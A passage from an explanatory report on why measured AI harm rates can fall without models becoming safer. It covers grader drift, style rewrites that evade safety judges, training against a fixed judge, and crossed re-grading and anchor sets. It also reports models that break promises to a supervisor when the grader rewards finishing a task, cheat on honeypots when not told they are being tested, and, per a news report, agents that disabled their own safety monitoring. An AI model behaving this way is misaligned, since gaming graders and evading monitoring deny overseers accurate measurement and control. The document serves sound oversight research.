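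Something similar can happen in a factory. Suppose an inspector learns to find scratches on polished steel and catches 90% of them in a qualification test. The factory then switches to brushed steel, whose grain hides fine scratches. The inspector's eyesight and the written standard stay the same, but the catch rate drops. The 90% figure applied only to that inspector checking polished steel. A supervisor would probably expect trouble because brushed steel looks different, but a change in how a model phrases its answers is easier to overlook.

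In Fiedler's exam experiment, for example, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's biology answers but only 0.18 on Gemma 3's. Tuning a grader on one set of outputs can also make it look more accurate than it will be on the next. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers adjusted its prompt until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 of 54 code repositories. On all 54 it matched 51.9% of the time, which implies about 41% on the 39 not used for tuning.

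### The same harm in a different style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed the style of outputs while keeping the harm the same. They took 100 human-labelled responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one three times, as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person then labelled the rewrites, and these labels matched the originals for all the lists and stories and for 99% of the news reports.

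The researchers ran four open safety judges on every version. The table compares the original responses with the stories, and the true harm rate is 50% in both.

| Judge | Harmful responses missed (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 → 18 | 11 → 7 | 55% → 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 25 → 35 | 5 → 2 | 30% → 17% |
| WildGuard | 1 → 6 | 6 → 3 | 55% → 47% |
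| Llama Guard 3 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 9 | 54% → 58% |

Three of the judges became more lenient, missing more harmful responses and raising fewer false alarms. Both changes lower the measured rate. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter. The news style doubled the HarmBench classifier's misses to 12 but hardly affected the other judges, and the lists made little difference to any of them. How much a given style lowers sensitivity depends on the judge, so a developer can't look up one figure for each style.

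The sample is small, and WildGuard's five extra misses could be due to chance, though chance is a less plausible explanation for the HarmBench classifier's twelve. Retraining would also rarely turn all of a model's answers into stories. The result is best read as proof that a frozen grader can produce a large false drop, and it gives little evidence of how often this happens.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), an earlier comparison covering more models, ran nine safety judges on responses from ten models and reported an F1 score for each pairing. F1 combines a judge's sensitivity with the share of its flags that are correct. One judge, Aegis-Guard-D, scored 31% on responses from Llama 2 and 89% on those from Zephyr. The paper suggests that some judges do poorly on unfamiliar models because their training data came from a single model.

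That explanation doesn't fit all the results. Llama-Guard was trained on responses by Llama models, yet eight of the nine judges, including Llama-Guard, scored lowest on Llama 2. A likelier reason is that F1 falls when harmful responses are rare, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% has an F1 of 92% when half the responses are harmful, but 63% when one in twenty is. Llama 2 may have given fewer harmful responses than the other models, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the variation comes from sensitivity.

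### Human labels for outputs that a judge had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses far more human labels. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set and applied five attack methods to four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, screened the responses, and people scored the ones it flagged on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Scores of 3 or more counted as harmful.

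People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful (22%) and 5,205 harmless, so nearly four in five flags were false alarms. The paper swaps the two percentages, but its counts and its remark that higher scores were rarer both support 22% as the harmful share.

The researchers next tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every combination of model and attack. The judges' average accuracy was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so this corresponds to a J below 0.2.

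The judges' accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the category of harm. For undisguised requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Another attack could make Gemma's responses the harder ones to judge. Moving the threshold would not have helped much, because the judge JailJudge scored a harmful response from Llama above a harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Accuracy also differed widely between individual requests, and keeping only the 41 that the judges handled best raised their average accuracy to 70%.

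The paper's main finding is that these errors inflate harm rates, which is the opposite of a false drop. When the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of flags that were correct, the attack that had looked most effective on one model ranked as the least effective.

The study cannot measure what StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses it passed. The labelled data would look the same whether the 1,437 harmful responses were nearly all the harm in the original outputs or a small part of it. The results for the other four judges have the same gap, because the study counts their misses only on responses that StrongREJECT caught. It therefore leaves out any harm that all five judges would pass.

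Screening also removed the easy cases. Most attacks ended in plain refusals, which judges usually recognise, and labelling thousands of them would have used up the budget. One judge had already marked the remaining harmless responses as harmful. The near-chance accuracy therefore probably understates how well judges would do on an ordinary week's outputs, although it may be about right for the difficult ones.

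### Training and choosing models by the grader's verdicts

In the cases so far, the outputs changed for reasons unrelated to the grader. But developers also use graders to train models and to decide which version to release. The comparison with factory inspection is limited here because a steel part does not adapt to the inspector, although its supplier might, for example by neglecting the part's length after learning that the buyer measures only its diameter. Training can have the same effect without anyone intending it, because it makes outputs that the grader passes more likely, whether they are harmless or the grader overlooked the harm.

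Suppose a grader catches 95% of obvious harm and 5% of subtle harm, and raises no false alarms. Training then removes 90% of the obvious harm. The table shows three possibilities for what happens to the subtle harm.

| | Obvious harm | Subtle harm | True harm rate | Measured harm rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.8% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.72% | 86% |
| Subtle harm stays the same | 0.18% | 0.2% | 0.38% | 0.18% | 48% |
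| Subtle harm triples | 0.18% | 0.6% | 0.78% | 0.20% | 26% |
| Subtle harm grows tenfold | 0.18% | 2.0% | 2.18% | 0.27% | 12% |

With 4,000 outputs a week, the lower control limit is 1.1%, and all three new readings fall far below it. One week's data would barely distinguish the three, even though the model is much safer in one case and slightly more harmful in another. Correcting the last reading with the old sensitivity would put the true rate at about 0.3% instead of 2.18%.

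Sensitivity drops if training reduces the harm the grader catches by a larger proportion than the harm it misses, even if the subtle harm never increases. One would expect this from training on the grader's verdicts.

Choosing among finished versions has a weaker effect. Suppose ten versions each have a true harm rate of 2%, and the grader's sensitivity to them averages 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer grades 4,000 outputs from each and picks the version with the lowest measured rate, that rate will average about 1.26%, compared with 1.60% for a typical version. Most of the gap is sampling luck, which grading fresh outputs would remove. The chosen version would then average about 1.53%, still below 1.60% because the developer tends to pick a version whose harm the grader misses more often.

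### What happened when researchers trained on a fixed judge

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with rewards from a fixed safety judge. In most runs this was Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Two outside judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, scored the same responses but did not influence the training. The researchers counted "passed harm", responses that an outside judge rated harmful but the training judge had passed with high confidence, and compared the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299.

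When the reward on harmful requests followed Jev's probability, passed harm fell in all 11 runs by Qwen3Guard's count, but in nine of them it became a larger share of the remaining harm. In one Llama run, Qwen3Guard's overall harm rate on harmful requests fell 71%, from 13.9% to 4.0%, while passed harm fell only 25%, from 1.74% to 1.30%. The model did improve, but a chart based on Jev's verdicts would probably have exaggerated the improvement.

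Another run used WildGuard as the training judge. The harm rate measured by Qwen3Guard fell from 8.8% to 0.4%. By gpt-oss's count, harmful responses that WildGuard passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of all responses, and from a tenth to two-thirds of all the harm gpt-oss found. These figures imply that gpt-oss's total fell from about 10% to 3%. Both outside judges therefore measured less harm, but the drop was about twentyfold by Qwen3Guard's measure and threefold by gpt-oss's. Most of the disputed responses opened with a refusal and then gave the requested content. In a repeat of this run, the rise in harm that WildGuard passed was smaller and could have been due to chance.

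The form of the reward mattered too. In two Llama runs, the researchers rounded Jev's probability to pass or fail. According to Qwen3Guard, passed harm rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. During the same training, the harm rate on the separate HarmBench test fell from 29% to about 17%. A developer who watched only HarmBench would have seen an improvement while Jev was passing more harm.

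These percentages are uncertain because the outside judges also make mistakes. Two people labelled 200 responses from the end of two Jev runs. Of the 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, only 13% were harmful according to the final label. Lee, Moon and colleagues conclude that the outside judges overstate passed harm seven- to ninefold. But the two labellers often disagreed (kappa 0.21), and nobody checked the WildGuard runs by hand. The human labels also cover only the end of training, so they can't confirm whether passed harm rose or fell.

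### Models that follow the grader's preferences

The models in those runs could have drifted towards behaviour the judge misses without having any representation of a judge. A more capable model may learn what graders reward and act on that knowledge. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

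Behaviour alone can't show this when the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. The other copy's documents swap the two styles. If each copy then writes code in the style its own documents link to the grader, the model is putting the grader's reward ahead of what users prefer. The researchers put these claims in training documents because a model might recognise a statement in the prompt as a test.

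*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied its method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages sided with the grader more strongly, while preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish the task only by using it.

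| Stage of training | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The method also identified models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one of them, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

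None of these figures is a harm rate, and the study did not measure any grader's sensitivity. Its documents described what the grader would reward, so the study doesn't show that models find what a real grader misses by themselves. The evidence on training over time comes from a single run, mostly on short coding tasks. A model that follows an accurate grader will also do less harm wherever the grader's standards apply.

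The late model's honesty still depended heavily on whether it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. A low measured harm rate is good evidence that such a model satisfies the grader, but weaker evidence about harms the grader tends to pass, because the grader's verdicts do not discourage them. Højmark and colleagues add that good safety scores would then no longer distinguish well-behaved models from those that behave well only where a grader rewards it.

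### Graders from the same family

Developers often grade a model with another from the same family, as Anthropic does when it uses one Claude model to grade another. If graders are lenient towards their own family, they catch a smaller share of its harmful outputs. The measured harm rate can then drop when the developer switches to a model more closely related to the grader, or when retraining makes the model's text more like the grader's.

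*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested for such favouritism in general answer quality. Judges from four open model families chose the better of two answers, for every pairing of the families. The study compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. Qwen and Yi each received 7.6 percentage points more support from their own judge than from the others, and the range over all four families was 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing how one judge treats its own family and the others is misleading, because some families write better answers. By that measure, Qwen's judge favoured its own answers by 16 points and Yi's judge showed no favouritism, largely because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

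Familiarity may explain much of this. Text from their own family was more predictable to the judges, and adjusting for predictability reduced the effect by 61%. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found that GPT and Claude judges tend to score their own families' answers higher, although Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower.

The evidence on verdicts about harm is mixed. In the *X-AgentRed* results from the previous section, each of the two graders was relatively lenient towards its own maker's model, but that comparison covers only four models.

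Two safety benchmarks found no clear favouritism. *CAREBench* (2026), which covers child safety, checked whether judges gave lower failure rates to models from their own family than to others. Real differences in safety between the models could hide a bias in that comparison, just as quality hid Yi's bias. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which covers mental health, found that a GPT judge and a Gemini judge agreed on 60% of verdicts about GPT-3.5 and 62% about Gemini 2.5. This is weak evidence too, because equal favouritism by both judges would also produce similar agreement rates. Fiedler's experiment is a better comparison, though it used exam answers. A Gemma judge and a Mistral judge both underrated Gemma 3 in biology, by almost the same amount.

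Related models can also share blind spots without any favouritism, so a second grader may be of limited value. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a Qwen model answered factual questions that included a misleading appeal to authority. When another Qwen model checked the answers, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.0%. A checker from a different family did better on three of the study's four kinds of misleading cue.

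Judges from different model families also share many mistakes. Before any training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. At a matched level of confidence, Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30 and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about three. Newer and larger models may not catch these mistakes either. Lee, Moon and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 ten responses from the Jev training runs that Jev had confidently passed but whose final human label was harmful. Neither model caught more than one, though the two human labellers had disagreed on all ten.

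## Drops caused by what was sampled or tested

Even a perfect grader can judge only the outputs it receives. If those outputs start coming from different users, or from prompts the model has learned to handle, the harm rate can fall even though the model is no safer in ordinary use.

### A changed mix of users

Suppose a developer offers the same model in a free app and to business customers. Harmful outputs appear in 4.4% of conversations in the free app and 0.4% of conversations with business customers. The developer then signs up several large companies.

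| | Harm rate | Conversations before | Harmful before | Conversations after | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free app | 4.4% | 30,000 | 1,320 | 30,000 | 1,320 |
| Business customers | 0.4% | 45,000 | 180 | 170,000 | 680 |
| Total | 2.0% → 1.0% | 75,000 | 1,500 | 200,000 | 2,000 |

The total harm rate halves from 2% to 1%, although neither group's rate has changed. In a weekly sample of 4,000 outputs, the lower control limit is 1.34%, so the drop looks like a clear signal. Yet the number of harmful conversations has risen by a third. If both groups' harm rates had risen by 50%, the total rate would still have fallen, to 1.5%.

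To check for this, the developer can apply the new rates to the old shares of traffic. Here that gives 40% × 4.4% + 60% × 0.4% = 2%, so the change in mix explains the whole drop. Demographers call this direct standardisation and use it to compare death rates between younger and older populations. It works only for differences that the developer has recorded. If the free app's users also shift between languages, the app's own rate can change, so the developer has to repeat the calculation by language, country and topic. The Western Electric handbook similarly warns that when a p-chart covering too many characteristics signals, the shop may not know which one changed.

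The mix of topics also affects harm rates in tests. In multi-turn tests, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Claude Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer model. A combined harm rate for these topics could rise or fall depending on how many conversations the developer ran on each.

### Filters and moves to other products

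The Western Electric handbook also warns against taking samples after someone has screened the product, because the information needed for control is "probably being thrown out along with the defectives". An AI developer samples after screening in the same way if it adds a filter that blocks risky conversations and samples only those that get through.

Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 conversations would be harmful, and a new filter blocks 1,000 of those along with 500 acceptable ones. The harm rate among the remaining 98,500 falls from 2% to 1.02%. The filter may well protect people, but the model has not improved, and its harm rate will rise again if attackers learn to get past the filter. The developer could identify this cause from the log of blocked conversations, which would show 1,500 blocks beginning in the week of the drop. The developer can also run the model privately on a sample of the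 blocked requests and grade the results.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes filters that either end a conversation or pass it to a less capable model. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, the filters passed blocked cybersecurity conversations to Claude Opus 4.8 and blocked biology conversations to Claude Opus 5. If a developer charts each model separately, the riskiest conversations then move from one model's chart to another's.

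Anthropic also repeated part of its automated audit, in which other AI models probe the tested model for bad behaviour, with the filters switched on. Several scores got slightly worse because the replacement models behaved less well, though they were also less able to help with anything dangerous. Filters can therefore improve one model's scores while the system as a whole does slightly worse on some measures. Running the same test with and without filters separates the two effects. Recording which setting each test used also matters. For example, Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so a later test with them could show a drop for that reason alone.

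Users can also choose to switch products. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for Mythos. If many security firms switch, Fable will receive fewer requests about breaking into computers. Most of those requests were presumably legitimate, so the measured harm rate would fall mainly because the grader had fewer borderline outputs to flag by mistake. People with harmful aims may instead switch to a competitor's product.

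A developer could detect users moving between its own products by charting all the products together or by recording when each customer switched. Neither method helps when users leave for a competitor. The developer would then see only that requests of a certain kind had become rarer, and that the model handled the remaining ones no better than before.

### Missing records

If logs go missing at random, the sample shrinks but the harm rate stays about the same. The rate falls only if harmful conversations are more likely than others to go missing. Suppose 5% of conversations are very long, and 20% of those contain a harmful output, compared with 1.05% of the rest. The overall harm rate is about 2%. If a storage fault discards every very long conversation, the rate falls to 1.05%, even though 95% of the records remain.

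Anthropic had a related problem when it looked for cases in which its models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That count was too low because nobody had collected another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff found them later while assembling records for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

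The AI systems being monitored can also cause recording to fail. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

A developer can detect missing records by comparing the number of logged conversations with an independent count, such as the one it uses for billing. It needs to do this separately for each product and conversation length, since a 5% shortfall overall may mean that all the long conversations are missing. The developer can also send known harmful conversations through the live system from test accounts and check that they reach the grader, much as a factory supervisor plants defective parts.

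### Old prompts and weaker testing

Changes in traffic don't affect a red-team test with fixed prompts, but the prompts become less useful for measuring safety as they become known. Developers often train a model to refuse the prompts that worked on its predecessor. The model may learn to recognise their wording without becoming safer when someone phrases the request differently.

Prompts can also reach a model through the internet. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model taking the test can find them. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Leaks raise the BrowseComp score because the test measures ability, but in a harm test they would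 be more likely to lower the harm rate, because a model that knows the prompts can learn the expected refusals.

*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing details of particular evaluations from the text that models learn from. Cam acknowledges that the case for this so far rests heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments. Removing those details wouldn't help if the developer had trained the model directly on the test prompts.

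The developer can check whether the old prompts have become stale by running both versions of the model on them and on new prompts about the same topics. The results might look like these.

| | Old prompts | Fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 5% | 5% |
| New model | 1% | 4% |

The previous model's results show that the two sets are about equally difficult. Without them, a high rate on the fresh prompts could mean that those prompts were harder. The new model has improved greatly on the old prompts but much less on the fresh ones, where a fall from 5% to 4% could easily be chance with 1,000 prompts in each set. It is also useful to compare results on static prompts with results from tests in which the attacker can adapt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers static jailbreak prompts and multi-turn jailbreaks separately, and a harm rate that fell only on the static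 prompts would suggest that they had become outdated.

The measured harm rate also depends on how hard testers try. Suppose each attempt at getting a harmful output has a 2% chance of success. A tester who makes 50 independent attempts per request will succeed on 64% of requests, but one who stops after 20 will succeed on only 33%. A shorter deadline could therefore nearly halve the measured harm rate. Checking for this requires the number of attempts and hours spent on each request. Anthropic reports about 4,100 investigations, based on about 2,100 starting instructions, for most measures in the Mythos 5.1 audit, but only about 720 for the audit with filters. Running fewer investigations does not by itself lower an average score, but it makes rare failures easier to miss.

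These numbers don't capture the testers' skill, which may change if experienced testers leave or the developer replaces the AI model that conducts the attacks. The best comparison is to have the current testers attack both the new version of the tested model and the previous one in the same week, without telling them which is which. If they find less harm in the previous version than earlier tests did, the testing has probably become weaker.

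### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Like a steady rate of inspection errors, this effect causes a sudden drop in the measured harm rate only if it changes, for instance because a new version recognises more tests or reacts more strongly to them.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports what looks like a drop of this kind. The experiment used a honeypot, a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

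On a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it lied and exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. If that is right, a developer replacing Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.2 would see cheating on honeypots fall by two-thirds with little improvement elsewhere. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The extra line may also have acted as a hint to behave well, which is different from a model recognizing a test on its own.

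Steering changes a model's recognition of tests without changing the prompt. Researchers find a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes tests from real use, then strengthen or weaken it while the model writes. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview and reported the results in the model's *System Card* (2026). According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary, weakening the pattern made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with the pattern weakened, the model showed misaligned behaviour less often than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Recognition of tests thus seems to explain part of the model's good results, but not all of its advantage over the older models.

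*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found that steering Llama 3.1 8B changed how often HarmBench attacks succeeded. The direction of such effects depends on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) steered Qwen3-32B and collected 500 responses at every setting to each of 55 harmful requests that often made it suspect a test. The model complied more often when it thought its abilities were being tested than when it thought its safety was. The researchers could not assign these beliefs at random, so some of the difference may come from the requests themselves.

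Anthropic found related behaviour in an early version of Mythos 5.1. In some transcripts, the model's internal activity indicated that it thought the setting was fake and the test was about refusal, yet it complied. A model that believes nothing is real may also take more dangerous actions, which would raise the harm rate.

It is hard to tell how much models' recognition of tests affects current results. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's analysis of internal activity during its audits. Anthropic linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but cheema points out that it gives little indication of whether those choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

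If recognition prevented all harm in those transcripts, and they would otherwise have been as harmful as the rest, the increase from 35% to 43% would lower the measured harm rate by about 12%. That is too little to explain a halved rate. The effect could be much larger if the increase came mainly in the scenarios most likely to produce harmful outputs.

Counting how often a model mentions a test is a poor way to check whether it recognises one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models whose internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. When the models answered prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of suspicion. Across prompts, the correlation between the internal and stated signs was below 0.19, though this may be partly because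 the internal measure was rough.

A better check is to rewrite test prompts to resemble real use, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* recommends. The paper also recommends control rewrites, which can show whether new wording alone changes the result. The developer then tests the old and new models on both the original and the realistic prompts. If the harm rate drops on the original prompts but not on the realistic ones, the new model is probably reacting to signs of a test. OpenAI went further for GPT-6 Astra by forecasting misbehaviour from simulated use of Codex inside the company. After release, the developer can compare such results with live traffic. A real improvement should also appear there if the mix of users and the filters have stayed the same.

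## Finding out whether the grader or the model changed

A developer who has kept old outputs can measure how much of a drop comes from the grader by grading them again. The outputs haven't changed, so if the current grader flags fewer of them than before, the grader has changed. This test costs little because it needs no human labels.

### Crossed re-grading

In crossed re-grading, the developer runs both the old and new graders on both the old and new outputs. Suppose each sample contains 4,000 outputs and the measured harm rate has fallen from 2.0% to 0.9%.

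| | Old outputs | New outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| New grader | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The chart already contains the 2.0% and the 0.9%, so only the other two figures require extra work. Switching graders lowers the rate by 1.0 point on either set of outputs, and switching outputs lowers it by 0.1 points with either grader. The change of grader therefore accounts for 1.0 point of the 1.1-point fall, and the change in outputs accounts for the rest.

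The grader's share of the drop is well established because both graders judged the same 4,000 old outputs, of which the old grader flagged 80 and the new one 40. The remaining 0.1 points of the drop come from comparing two different samples, and the 95% margin of error for that comparison is about 0.4 points with the new grader and 0.6 with the old one. The model may therefore have improved slightly, stayed the same or become slightly worse.

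People can then read and label the old outputs on which the two graders disagree, of which there are at least 40. These labels show whether the new grader misses more harm or raises fewer false alarms. People can skip the outputs on which the graders agree, since those add equally to both graders' harm rates.

It is not always this clear how much of a drop comes from the grader and how much from the model. Suppose a developer had replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Opus 4.8 and also changed the grader from Claude Opus 5 to GPT-5.6. In the X-AgentRed results, the measured harm rate would have fallen from 46.0% to 19.6%. The new model is 29.6 points better according to the old grader, which is more than the entire 26.4-point fall, but only 4.0 points better according to the new one. Re-grading can't show which figure is right, so the developer needs human labels.

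Some graders also give different verdicts on a second run, as the Gemma grader did for 9 of 332 responses. Running the current grader twice on the old outputs shows how much of any difference in verdicts is noise. If a real difference remains, the developer can swap the model, rubric, parser and threshold one at a time to find the cause. Swapping the parser or threshold takes almost no work if the developer has stored the grader's full text and scores.

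In March 2026, Anthropic re-graded Claude Sonnet 4.6's stored answers to BrowseComp problems after improving the program that detects unintended solutions. The new program found nine cases that the old one had missed. Anthropic marked them wrong without running the model again, so the fall in score from 74.72% to 74.01% came entirely from the grading. But Anthropic re-checked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, so that configuration's score is no longer strictly comparable with those of the other single-agent configurations.

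### When the old grader is gone

A provider may have retired the old grader's model by the time the drop appears. The developer still has the old verdicts and can run the new grader on the old outputs, which gives three of the four figures. In the first example, these are enough to attribute 1.0 points to the grader and 0.1 to the outputs. In the X-AgentRed example, the developer would attribute 22.4 points to the grader and 4.0 to the model, without learning that the old grader measured a much larger improvement. Running both graders side by side for a few weeks before the retirement date avoids losing the fourth figure.

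If the developer kept the harm rate but not the outputs, it can run the old model again on the same prompts, provided the model hasn't changed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists older models' scores beside Astra's, but these may come from later versions of the older models than the ones first released. If an older model's score differs from the one in an earlier card, the cause could therefore be the grader, the test or a change in the model.

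### How exam boards and Pinterest do it

Exam boards have the same problem with human graders. NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, tests schoolchildren nationwide every few years and reports whether they have improved. Its current graders also mark a pool of answers from an earlier test, and the agency compares their marks with the original ones, which it calls trend scoring. If the new graders are stricter on the old answers, a fall in this year's marks may not mean that children have learned less.

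Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) show in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that the usual comparisons of old and new scores can mislead when the old answers are sampled based on their original scores, and that this also applies to automated scoring. Suppose an unchanged but noisy harm grader flags 2% of outputs. On a second run, it flags 80% of those again, along with 0.4% of the outputs it passed before, so the total is still about 2%. If the developer re-grades 100 flagged and 100 passed outputs, the number of flags falls from 100 to about 80, which makes the grader seem more lenient. Weighting the two groups by their shares of all outputs, 2% and 98%, corrects the error.

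According to Dobi and colleagues, Pinterest routinely responds to an alert by having its language model label the same sampled posts again. Policy experts also examine the flagged posts that affect the estimate most before anyone accepts the change as real. If the labeller turns out to be biased, the team measures its error rates again and recalculates the estimates for the affected days.

Pinterest is especially suspicious of rises, because most labelling errors for rare violations are false alarms. This is almost the reverse of Montgomery's warning, but the two are compatible, because a grader can also cause a drop by raising fewer false alarms or missing more harm. Drops are harder to investigate by reading, because any missed harm is among the thousands of outputs that the grader passed, whereas after a rise experts can read the newly flagged outputs.

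### Anchor sets

An anchor set is a fixed collection of outputs with frozen human labels, which the current grader re-scores at intervals. It can reveal a change in the grader as it happens, whereas crossed re-grading usually begins after a drop. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) uses an anchor set to decide whether a fall in quality scores comes from an AI product or from its judge.

Li's method uses two monitors. The main monitor tracks the product and raises an alarm if quality falls in any topic. A cheap model scores every response on several qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and a stronger model, the judge, scores about 30% of the responses. The anchor monitor tracks the judge by having it score one of 200 anchors, picked at random, after every five responses.

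For each anchor, the method calculates the gap between the judge's score and the human label. The anchors and labels never change, so the average gap can change only if the judge changes. The judge doesn't have to agree with people, since one that always scored 0.1 too high would have a steady gap of 0.1 and cause no alarm.

An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for constant checking, because every look gives chance another opportunity to produce a false alarm. Li accumulates the evidence by betting instead. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, before each anchor's score arrives, that the gap will be lower than it used to be. With the gap rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each result multiplies the gambler's money by

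1 + λ(q − g),

where q is the original judge's average gap, g is the new gap, and λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results.

If the judge hasn't changed, g averages q and the bet is fair. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 dollars. With five qualities, Li's method has ten gamblers, since for each quality one bets that the gap has fallen and another that it has risen. The alarm sounds when any of them reaches 100 dollars, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitor runs and however often somebody checks it.

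Suppose a change lowers the judge's scores by 0.15, which moves the rescaled gap from 0.50 to 0.425. With λ = 1, the gambler's money grows by 7.5% per anchor and would pass 100 dollars after 64 anchors if every gap were exactly average. Real gaps vary, which slows the growth.

A stricter judge also lowers the scores in the main monitor, which may then raise an alarm even though the product hasn't changed. Li therefore adds a guard window, a waiting period that gives the anchor monitor time to detect the change in the judge. With a window of 300 responses, there are three possible verdicts.

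- **None:** neither monitor raises an alarm.
- **Judge:** the anchor monitor raises an alarm, and the main monitor either stays silent or raised its own no more than 300 responses earlier.
- **System:** the main monitor raises an alarm, and the anchor monitor is still silent 300 responses later.

### How well the anchors worked

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 responses, with any change coming after the first 300. One set of streams used answers from AI assistants and the other used summaries. For the new judge version, Li switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. For the stricter prompt, Li instructed the original judge to choose the lower score when in doubt.

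| What changed | Correct verdicts, assistant answers | Correct verdicts, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter judge prompt, with or without a real fall in quality | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Real fall in quality only | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

The method caught the version change in all 60 runs, which is impressive because the change raised average scores by no more than 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it needed a large set of anchors. With 50 anchors, and one scored after every 20 responses, it caught the same change in 4 of 60 runs. In a comparison with other methods, Li also reports a detection rate of 97% for the larger set. That comparison seems to exclude alarms that came before the change, which would mean that two of the 60 detections were false alarms.

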